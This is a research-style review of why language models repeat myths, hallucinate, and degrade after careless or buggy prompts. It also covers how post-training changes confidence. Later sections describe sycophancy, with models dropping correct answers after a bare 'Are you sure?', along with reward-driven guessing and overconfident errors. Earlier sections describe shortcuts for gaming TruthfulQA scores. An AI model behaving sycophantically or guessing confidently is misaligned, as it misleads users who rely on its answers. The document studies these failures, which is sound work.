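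A false answer could also have a cause other than imitation, such as confusing wording. Lin and colleagues made three checks:

- They looked at GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to select questions. Its largest version was 17 percentage points less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size.
- They changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception. GPT-3 falsely placed the origin of fortune cookies in China, but it correctly placed chocolate chip cookies in the United States. On these altered questions, larger models did better.
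- They reworded the original questions, and the scores hardly changed. In one published example, GPT-3 gave a goldfish a three-second memory under both wordings.

These checks make it unlikely that odd wording caused most of the errors. They are good evidence that models repeat particular false answers from their training text, but not that those answers came from question-answering sites, since myths about mirrors and goldfish also appear in books, films and news articles. Lin and colleagues did not run the stronger test of training models on text with and without a particular myth.

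### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice version

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which is easier to grade. The original method scored each answer separately by the probability the model gave it. Other researchers later showed models all the options at once, which created a shortcut. Several of the false options were often paraphrases of one another, so none of them could be the single right answer. In the post *Gaming TruthfulQA*, the researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules that exploit such patterns could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question.

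In response, Evans, Chua and Lin released a version with one true and one false answer to each question (*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, 2025). Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it, which is unsurprising because guessing is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with the original five or six. They took the higher scores as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options, but the very high correlation between models' scores on the two versions is better evidence of this.

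The corrected version also has a shortcut. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without using the questions. Negation was the most useful clue. According to the paper's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues also cite *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), in which a small language model reached 83% after training on the answer choices alone.

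The true answer to a question about a myth naturally begins with "no", so a model that tends to deny things could score well without knowing much. Neither shortcut affects the main results from 2021, because people graded answers that the models had written themselves.

### More recent pretrained models

The trend toward worse answers in larger models did not last. Lin and colleagues later added results for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. The largest Gopher models improved slowly with size on the multiple-choice test. We can't tell from this whether the filtering or the extra size made the difference.

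*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that by 2025, larger pretrained models generally did better on TruthfulQA but scored substantially below post-trained models of similar general ability. The post gives no separate scores for pretrained models. It also describes the trend as unclear for written answers and for the corrected version, so the evidence for improvement comes mainly from the older multiple-choice format, which has the most obvious shortcut. The safest conclusion is that newer pretrained models repeat fewer common myths than GPT-3 did but still repeat some that they could avoid.

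### Errors from error-free text

A pretrained model can also give false answers that nobody ever posted. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining would lead to some errors even if every statement in the training text were true. To illustrate, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

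The proof connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random, plausible errors. Then use the model as a classifier, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − V/E − δ

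where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies around the threshold. V/E is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining tends to make δ small too. So if a model can't tell true statements from false ones, it will also write false ones. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

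Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions, because when many facts have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. The exact bound subtracts small corrections, which total about one percentage point with a billion training examples and well-matched probabilities.

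An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. TruthfulQA mostly asks about well-known subjects, where the model has probably seen both the truth and the myth many times. Kalai and colleagues treat copied errors as a separate cause, which they call "garbage in, garbage out".

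A model guessing a birthday may give a new date each time it is asked, while one repeating a myth should keep giving the same answer, as GPT-3 did about the goldfish. Asking a question several times is therefore an easy first check on whether an error is inherited, though a model can also repeat a wrong guess.

### How a model can be more accurate than its average source

Suppose 100 people answer a question and 40 are right. If a model reproduces these frequencies and a program samples answers from them, the answers will be right 40% of the time. But programs usually have a setting called temperature, which changes how strongly they favor probable answers. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low temperatures favor the most common answer, and at zero the program always picks it.

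The table shows how often the program would be right in two invented cases. In the first, the 60 wrong answers are spread evenly over six errors. In the second, 45 of the wrong answers repeat the same myth and the other 15 are spread evenly over three other errors.

| Temperature | Right when errors are scattered | Right when most errors are the same myth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
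| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

People can be equally accurate whether they make different errors or share the same one. Sampling a model at a low temperature works like taking a majority vote of their answers, which corrects scattered errors but reinforces a shared one. TruthfulQA's main results use a temperature of zero and questions chosen because people share a false belief, so these results are close to the worst case for a model.

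In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict moves in chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and a third on games between players rated up to 1500. The team estimated each model's rating from 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at around 1500, well above any player in their training data.

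This happens because weak players often find a reasonable move but make different blunders from one another. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised the share of moves that matched the chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a small number of positions. The team also proved that, if each training example is equally likely to come from any of the players, a model that samples at temperature 1 can't outperform the best of them.

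The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players it learned from. The team found less variety in those players' games and suspects that their moves were too similar for a vote to help. Low temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, so the effect is not limited to chess.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested shared errors more directly. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others they all followed one consistent false rule. He then compared the probability each model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies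 in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, partly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The exception was a false rule that changed only the first step, where the share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. So pretraining may slightly favor the truth over random mistakes, but it offers little protection against a mistake that many people make in the same way.

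A model trained on programming answers is more likely to repeat the widely copied code that accepts every security certificate than one person's typing error.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

A model's answer can depend on more than how often that answer appears in its training data. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group writers who tend to be truthful, using features such as a formal style, and infer from the prompt which group is writing. If this is right, a model could give a true answer that is rare in its training data when the text looks as if a reliable person wrote it.

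They first tested whether a model's internal state can be used to predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be truthful. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model with some post-training, and trained a simple classifier on its internal state after it had read each question. The classifier did better than guessing, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. The result fits the persona idea, but the classifier may have been detecting something simpler, such as a false assumption in the question.

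Next, they trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts. The share of answers that an automatic grader scored as truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

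A habit of saying "no" might explain part of this result, because many of TruthfulQA's true answers begin with that word. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering truthfulness to 31%, but a habit of agreeing with whatever a question suggests could also produce that drop.

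Their third experiment used a small network trained from scratch on equations, each labeled with the invented "agent" who wrote it. Every operation had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operation on 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning (addition) and 1 under the false one (subtraction). In one version of the data, each agent was either reliable across all operations or unreliable across all of them. The network then correctly predicted that a reliable agent would be right about an operation absent from that agent's training equations, and that an unreliable agent would be wrong. When each agent was right about some operations and wrong about others, the network's predictions showed no clear pattern.

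Joshi and colleagues also used simple classifiers to read both answers from the network's internal state. The classifiers recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79%, whether or not the agent was reliable. The network apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the agent. If large models do the same, a model that gives a false answer may still have computed the true one. But the experiment made the task easy by labeling every agent, while a large model has to infer the writer from the text.

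GPT-3's results under different prompts also fit the persona idea. The same model gave about half as many true and informative answers after the "harmful" prompt, which contained examples of a conspiracy theorist's answers, as it did after the prompt about Professor Smith.

### Nonsense questions and joke answers

There is much less evidence about jokes. The closest early trials tested GPT-3 on nonsense questions. In the 2020 blog post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the software engineer Kevin Lacker started with five serious trivia questions and their answers, then added new questions for GPT-3 to answer. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

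A person who wrote these replies would probably be joking, but GPT-3 may have been continuing a pattern in which every question had received a confident answer. A follow-up, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, supports this explanation. Its prompt included examples of nonsense questions answered with "yo be real". GPT-3 then gave this reply to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and treated 29 of 36 sensible ones as sensible. It could already identify most of the nonsense, but Lacker's prompt had included no examples of objecting to a question.

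The follow-up was small, and its prompt changed partway through to fix a mistake. GPT-3 also relied partly on superficial clues. After one of the nonsense examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, GPT-3 rejected a sensible question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating familiar questions from unusual ones, and tried a similar prompt that also allowed "I don't know". GPT-3 did better than chance but sometimes dismissed meaningful questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system.

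The TruthfulQA results include at least one clear joke. When the prompt presented the answer as part of a blog post, GPT-3 named the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, wrote that it was kidding, and then gave the Atlantic salmon as its real answer. So a pretrained model can joke in reply to a factual question, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

TruthfulQA can't give the rate either, because its graders had no category for jokes. When GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, the graders marked the answer false. They would have scored it the same whether it came from a story, a joke or a sincere belief in the training text.

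None of these studies measured how often pretrained models give joke answers. Researchers could take questions from a forum, have a model write replies, and ask people to label human and model replies without knowing which is which. At most 6% of replies in Reddit's question threads were labeled as humor. If a model joked at that rate, 1,000 replies would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Researchers would also need to vary the forum's name and the tone of the question, since a model might joke often in one setting and almost never in another.

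## Tests of whether a poor prompt brings a poor answer

GPT-3 gave fewer true answers after a prompt containing a conspiracy theorist's replies, but that prompt was full of false claims. A test of whether models match the quality of their prompts has to change only how skilled or careful the prompt looks. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2021, though few keep the task exactly the same. They often use computer code, because automatic tests can show whether a program works.

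### Buggy examples before a coding problem

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an early version of this test. It used Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. Codex had learned only to predict what comes next, so it was much closer to a pretrained model than to an assistant. The researchers used 158 short problems, each with a written description and automatic checks. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, usually one that returned a wrong result without an error message. Before each of the 158 problems, they placed three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or nothing.

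Codex wrote working code less often after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The paper shows this in a graph without giving exact pass rates. A comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so part of the gap may come from the correct examples helping rather than the buggy ones hurting.

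The new problem was worded identically in each version, so difficulty in understanding it can't explain the gap. Codex also had no wrong answer to copy, because the bugs were in code for other problems. It could still have repeated a type of mistake. The team also considered whether Codex did worse only because buggy code was unusual. They thought this unlikely, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it.

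### Flaws in the surrounding code

The effect looks far larger when the bug is in the code the model has to finish. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four small models solved between 41.1% and 54.9% of problems when they started from sound partial code. They solved between 0.5% and 3.1% when the partial code contained a potential bug, and between 3.9% and 9.3% when they had no partial code.

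Flawed completions of flawed code are poor evidence of quality matching. A model that continues flawed code in the usual way will produce a flawed program, however skilled the programmer it is imitating. In some cases, the models' most common continuations were the same with and without the bug, so the models had not reacted to it. A model can also reproduce a particular bug from its training text, in which case it has inherited a specific answer rather than matched the prompt's quality. In an example from *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), GPT-3.5 completed a piece of code with the same mistake that the code's programmers had originally made.

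In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) came closer to changing only how careful the prompt looked. They asked Copilot, GitHub's coding tool, for a function that removes an email address from a database. They then counted how many of its programs were vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands where the program expects ordinary text.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs |
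|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| A well-known programmer named as author | 4 of 25 |
| The study's lead author named as author | 11 of 24 |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Comment reworded | 10 of 25 |
| Misspelled words throughout | 13 of 23 |
| A secure database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| An insecure database function added above | 17 of 18 |

Misspellings raised the share of vulnerable programs from 24% to 57%, as quality matching would predict. But changes unrelated to skill, such as using tabs, also raised it, to 36% or 40%. The original prompt's 24% may therefore have been low by luck, and the difference between 57% and these other figures is small enough to be chance. The famous programmer's name made even less difference.

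The effect of the added function is much too large to be chance. It is also the easiest to explain as copying, because the function contained an insecure way to write a database command, which Copilot could reproduce without inferring anything about the programmer.

### Newer models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that resembles the Codex test. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. They then edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong. They scored each new step by whether the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make the next step count as wrong.

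Accuracy at the hundredth step fell as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after an error-free history but still did worse after one with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a history of mistakes with more mistakes. The drop in accuracy fits quality matching, and copying a single answer can't explain it, since each step requires a new total. But the models could also have picked up a simpler pattern from the history, that the totals don't have to add up.

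The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, even when every earlier total was wrong. The models did not refer back to the earlier answers in their reasoning, which may be why the errors did not make their answers worse.

Reasoning gives less protection when the wrong text is about the problem at hand. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem and told them to check each attempt before solving it. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one failed attempt lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91% to 85% and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, from 59% to 21%. But GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models lost little or nothing on problems from several of the other competitions tested.

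Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the failed attempt than solutions written from scratch were. This suggests that the models partly copied the attempt, since they could have made entirely different mistakes if they had only inferred that a weak solver was writing.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found larger losses in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a problem about shapes, accuracy fell by 39% on average. The team also tested seven small open models on difficult science questions with four options, planting one of the three wrong options at random. If the models' wrong answers had been random, about a third would have matched the planted one. The actual share ranged across models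 from 35% to 89% when the user suggested the planted answer, and from 75% to 99% when it appeared in ten earlier replies.

Errors in a prompt still lower the accuracy of fairly recent models, including some of the leading ones from 2025 and early 2026. But most of these tests put a wrong answer to the same question in the prompt, so they are better evidence that models repeat or build on what the prompt contains than that models lower their standard to match a careless writer.

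### Right answers in the middle layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside models for signs that they could have given better answers. The models sorted short texts into categories, such as positive and negative, after seeing up to 40 labeled examples in the prompt. In one version all the labels were correct, and in another they were consistently swapped, so that, for example, positive texts were marked negative and negative texts positive.

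GPT-J, a pretrained model with six billion parameters, chose the right label 65.5% of the time after correct examples and 37.4% after swapped ones, averaged over 14 datasets.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each updating an internal state. The model normally converts only the last state into word probabilities. Halawi and colleagues applied the same conversion to the earlier states to get the model's provisional answer at each layer. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped examples up to about layer 13, then rose with the correct examples and fell with the swapped ones. Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with swapped examples from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered accuracy with correct examples only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%.

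In some cases, then, the middle layers favored the right label and later layers overrode it. Stopping early recovered 10 of the 28 percentage points that GPT-J had lost. The gain was under 3 points in GPT-2 XL and under 1 in the larger GPT-NeoX, where it could be chance. Stopping early also improved results on most datasets when the examples were correct, so part of the gain may be unrelated to false examples.

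The team traced much of the effect in GPT-J to attention heads, parts of the model that carry information from earlier words to the current position. They picked five that focused on the labels of earlier examples from the same category. Switching off these heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between correct and swapped examples by an average of 38.9%, while switching off five random heads did little.

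These heads copy labels, and GPT-J's errors had the pattern that copying would produce. On tasks with three or more categories, it chose the specific wrong label implied by the examples more often as examples were added, reaching twice the initial rate after 40. However, a consistent swap is also a rule, so a model that gives the swapped labels is arguably following the prompt correctly.

Random labels contain no such rule, but GPT-J was still 15 percentage points less accurate with them than with correct labels. This may be partly because the model learns less about the task from random labels. The study is good evidence that a model can have a right answer available and not give it, but it does not show that the model inferred anything about the person who wrote the examples.

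### Estimates of skill in chess models

The best evidence that a model can infer a player's skill and lower its own play to match comes from chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million games. He then trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal state partway through a game, whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The classifier was right 90.5% of the time with the larger model and 69.3% with an untrained network of the same design. The model had learned to estimate skill because doing so helped it predict moves.

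To test whether the estimate affected play, Karvonen averaged the model's internal state separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The difference between the averages gave a "skill" direction that he could add to or subtract from the model's state. The table shows how often the larger model beat the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, over 5,000 games in each case.

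| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row is the closest match to a careless question, because random moves look like the play of a very weak player. The classifier labeled 99.4% of such games as low skill. The model's win rate after those moves was 53 percentage points lower than from a normal start, and adding skill recovered half of that loss. Strange positions are probably harder to play, but that can't explain the recovered half, because the positions on the board didn't change.

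Subtracting skill is weaker evidence because the change could have damaged the model, although more than 98% of the model's moves remained legal. Karvonen tried several settings and reported the best results, so the gain from adding skill may be somewhat overstated. The main difficulty is extending the result to language. A chess player's skill affects nearly every move, so estimating it is very useful for predicting the game. On a question-answering site, the asker and the answerer are different people, and the asker's spelling is a much weaker clue to the answerer's knowledge.

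### Careless wording without wrong answers

Misspelling a question makes it look careless without giving the model an error to copy. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested the effect of such errors in French. Frequent small surface errors lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points, depending on the model. Keyboard typos lowered it the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. In both model families tested, the larger models lost less accuracy.

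These losses include any trouble the models had reading the questions, so quality matching probably explains only part of them. They were also far smaller than the 26-point accuracy gap between careful and careless questions on the invented site. However, the models tested here included post-trained ones such as Gemma 3 27B, and pretrained models might react more strongly.

Much heavier damage to the prompt has larger effects. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested pretrained and post-trained models in many languages. At a typo rate of 40%, the accuracy of post-trained Gemma models on mathematics problems fell from about 48% to 33%, and pretrained models also lost accuracy. People would also struggle to read questions with that many typos, so the drop is weak evidence that the models were responding to how careless the writer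 seemed.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied writing skill more broadly. They started with Chinese requests that people had written to chatbots and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of skill. They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open models. Another model rated the responses on a five-point scale, using a good translation of the original request as a guide.

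Responses were rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each level that an aspect of the prompt's English improved on a four-level scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The responses tended to match the prompts in organization and vocabulary, but they did not pick up the prompts' spelling mistakes.

This looks like quality matching, but the tasks were writing tasks, such as editing a text or drafting a message, and the ratings measured general quality, not factual accuracy. The translations also differed in the information they contained. People who checked 100 of them rated how well they preserved the meaning at 4.13 out of 5 on average, and one thing that varied was how fully the writer developed an idea. Most relevantly, better spelling and punctuation still went with better responses when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with similar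 meanings.

Failures caused by missing information can easily look like effects of poor style. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied why beginning programmers struggled to get working code from models. They changed the technical vocabulary in students' prompts to test whether it caused the failures, and separately examined how students revised their prompts. Poor vocabulary was only correlated with failure, while the information in a prompt predicted success. Comparing prompts written by skilled and unskilled people would therefore exaggerate any tendency of models to respond to poorly written prompts with poor answers.

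### A control for apparent care

Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the question identical and putting a short passage before it, on an unrelated subject and apparently by the same asker. Two versions of the passage would give the same facts, one in careful writing and the other in careless writing, and neither would contain a wrong answer. It would also help to test a well-written prompt that includes wrong answers to other questions, and a carelessly written question with a note that an expert is answering.

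| Explanation | Careless passage, same question | Well-written wrong answers to other questions | Careless question, expert answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is hard to read | No drop | No drop | Drop remains |
| The model copies a pattern of errors | No drop | Drop | No drop |
| The model infers a careless or unskilled writer | Drop | Drop | Drop shrinks |

A careless passage might also distract the model simply because it is unusual. Researchers could check this with a passage that is just as unusual but skillfully written, such as old legal prose.

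None of the experiments described here did all of this with a pretrained language model. The Copilot test kept the task the same and varied the spelling and the author's name, but it produced only about 25 programs for each prompt. The French test measured accuracy but changed the questions themselves. The chess experiment went furthest in separating inferred skill from difficulty, because it changed the model's estimate of skill while keeping the position the same.

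Some audits of released assistants instead keep the question the same and change the user's stated level of education. This avoids the problem of unreadable spelling, but a model may simplify its answer for a less educated user, and graders could mistake the simpler answer for a less accurate one.

Even a clear drop in the full test would not show what caused it. On Stack Overflow, questions with low scores tend to have answers with low scores, but a model could also learn from student essays or abandoned code to link careless writing with errors. To find out whether the model learned this link from question-answering sites, researchers would have to train two models on the same questions, pairing the careless ones with poor answers for one model and with good answers for the other.

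## Comparisons before and after post-training

A post-trained assistant and the pretrained model it came from have learned from the same web pages, so if the pretrained model repeats a myth and the assistant corrects it, the difference must come from post-training. Researchers can make this comparison only when a developer releases both versions. Some developers also release the stages in between, as *Represented but misread* (2026) describes for the OLMo and Apertus models. Three lines of post-training start from the pretrained OLMo 3 7B model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that uses rewards without any example answers.

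### How post-training changes the mix of answerers

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant built from GPT-3, illustrates the older methods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, another name for a preference model. It gives each answer a number, called a reward, and the gap between two answers' rewards represents how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. Finally, OpenAI trained the assistant to make answers with high rewards more likely.

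Imitation can weaken all three habits, because the developer chooses who writes the answers. InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to work out what the writer of a prompt wanted, including a truthful answer. The model therefore learned from serious attempts to answer imperfect prompts, which is the opposite of quality matching. But the contractors were also told to skip very unclear prompts, much as Yahoo! Answers members skipped questions that made no sense, so the training data had the fewest examples for the prompts where carelessness causes the most trouble.

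In the reward step, the program tries to maximize the average of this quantity:

reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The old probability comes from the model that learned by imitation, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. If training found the best possible balance, the result would be:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

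An answer that was possible before this step would remain possible, however low its reward.

Suppose judges on the invented site give experts' answers a reward of 3, guessers' answers 1 and jokes 0, whether or not the question is careful. For simplicity, suppose also that the old probabilities match the site's mix of answerers.

| | Accuracy, careful question | Accuracy, careless question | Jokes in reply to a careless question |
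|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewards | 68% | 42% | 20% |
| After rewards, β = 1 | 86% | 73% | 3% |
| After rewards, β = 0.5 | 89% | 87% | 0.2% |

With the larger penalty, the accuracy gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 13. With the smaller one, it almost closes.

This works only if judges can tell experts from guessers. If guessers sound just as convincing and also get a reward of 3, jokes still become rare with β = 1, but accuracy reaches only 71% for careful questions and 52% for careless ones. Human judgment is therefore better at reducing jokes, which judges can usually spot, than errors that take expertise to notice. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time when comparing answers, so their rankings were a noisy measure even of what people preferred.

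For mathematics and code, developers can replace the judge with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. A hasty solution that fails then gets no reward, even if it reads well and the question was careless. *Apertus* (2025) suggests that this kind of training can matter a lot, since its post-trained models did comparatively poorly on mathematics and coding, and most competing models had been trained this way while they had not.

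A check penalizes low effort only when low effort makes an answer fail it. Code that accepts every security certificate can pass a test that only checks whether the app connects. Advice about a job or a relationship usually has no test. A model that learns to work carefully in mathematics might also do so when giving advice, but the reward does not ensure this.

Rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. Yahoo! Answers had a similar problem because members got points for any answer. *TruthRL* (2025) found that further training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only for accuracy produced more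 correct answers to factual questions but almost stopped the model from expressing uncertainty.

### Accuracy and confidence

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls the gains "small but significant". The smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The overall gain was a couple of percentage points smaller on questions that Lin and colleagues had not selected by testing them on GPT-3, so that selection accounts for only a little of the gain. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness when the two conflicted in training, which may have limited the improvement.

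When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to decline, while GPT-3 more often gave a false answer. Some of InstructGPT's advantage under that prompt therefore came from following the instruction better, and it may not have known more than GPT-3.

Lin and colleagues later reported that the largest InstructGPT models had started to improve with size again. By extending the trend in a straight line, they estimated that even a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, but progress was much faster. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with eight billion parameters, gave true and informative answers to 61.1% of the questions. However, the scores come from different graders, and changing the wording of the automatic judge's instructions shifted results by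 7 points. The gap between this score and the roughly 25% that an older study reported for a pretrained LLaMA model therefore doesn't reliably measure the effect of post-training.

Comparisons that use one method throughout are more reliable. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters, from pretraining to release. Post-training changed accuracy by a few percentage points on three multiple-choice tests and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. As with earlier TruthfulQA results, part of a change this large could come from the models becoming more or less likely to answer "no".

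The change in confidence was more consistent. Yao and colleagues measured the difference in log probability between each model's top two answers. Post-training multiplied the typical gap by 2 to 20. In the released models, the median probability of the chosen answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the share of answers that were correct.

If post-training multiplied every difference in log-probability between answers by the same number, the effect would be exactly that of lowering the sampling temperature. For a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, multiplying the difference by ten raises the first to 0.98. Real post-training is less uniform, but the comparison suggests that a model that leaned toward a shared misconception will give it more reliably, unless post-training also changes which answer is more likely.

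*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. On about 22,000 factual questions, five pretrained models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, while their post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. The chat format accounted for part of the increase, but post-trained models given the same plain prompts as the pretrained ones still made about 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether overall accuracy rose or fell, and some counts differ between tables, so the increase in confident errors is more certain than its exact size.

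Post-training also weakens a simple check for inherited errors, asking the same question several times. Huang and colleagues found that 68.4% of the post-trained models' confident errors were stable across ten more sampled answers. They also measured how well agreement between repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones, and the score fell from 0.78 for pretrained models to 0.51 for post-trained ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An error that an assistant repeats may be an old myth or a wrong guess that post-training has made consistent.

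### Agreement and length

People who judge answers also reward qualities other than accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that matching the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training a model with a reward model built from such preferences could increase several forms of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) summarizes these results and describes a case in which GPT-4 abandoned an answer after stating 98.9% confidence in it.

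Early studies had conflicting results on whether post-training creates sycophancy. Some found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions in the prompt, while others found almost no sign of this. Yao and colleagues explain much of the conflict by separating two behaviors.

In the first test, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. Every pretrained model moved toward the claimed answer. The models moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong, and this ranking of sources mostly survived post-training. Some of the effect was priming, because mentioning option B without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. Giving weight to an expert's statement is also often sensible, and a model could learn to do so from any text in which people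 quote experts and then agree with them, including forum threads.

In the other test, the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. The pretrained models usually kept their answers. Most released versions of the post-trained models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly. They also dropped between 6% and 52% of the answers they held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 models, the problem was worst after imitation training and became milder after preference training, which uses comparisons of better and worse answers. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. Imitation training can also produce the behavior, so preference training can't be the only cause.

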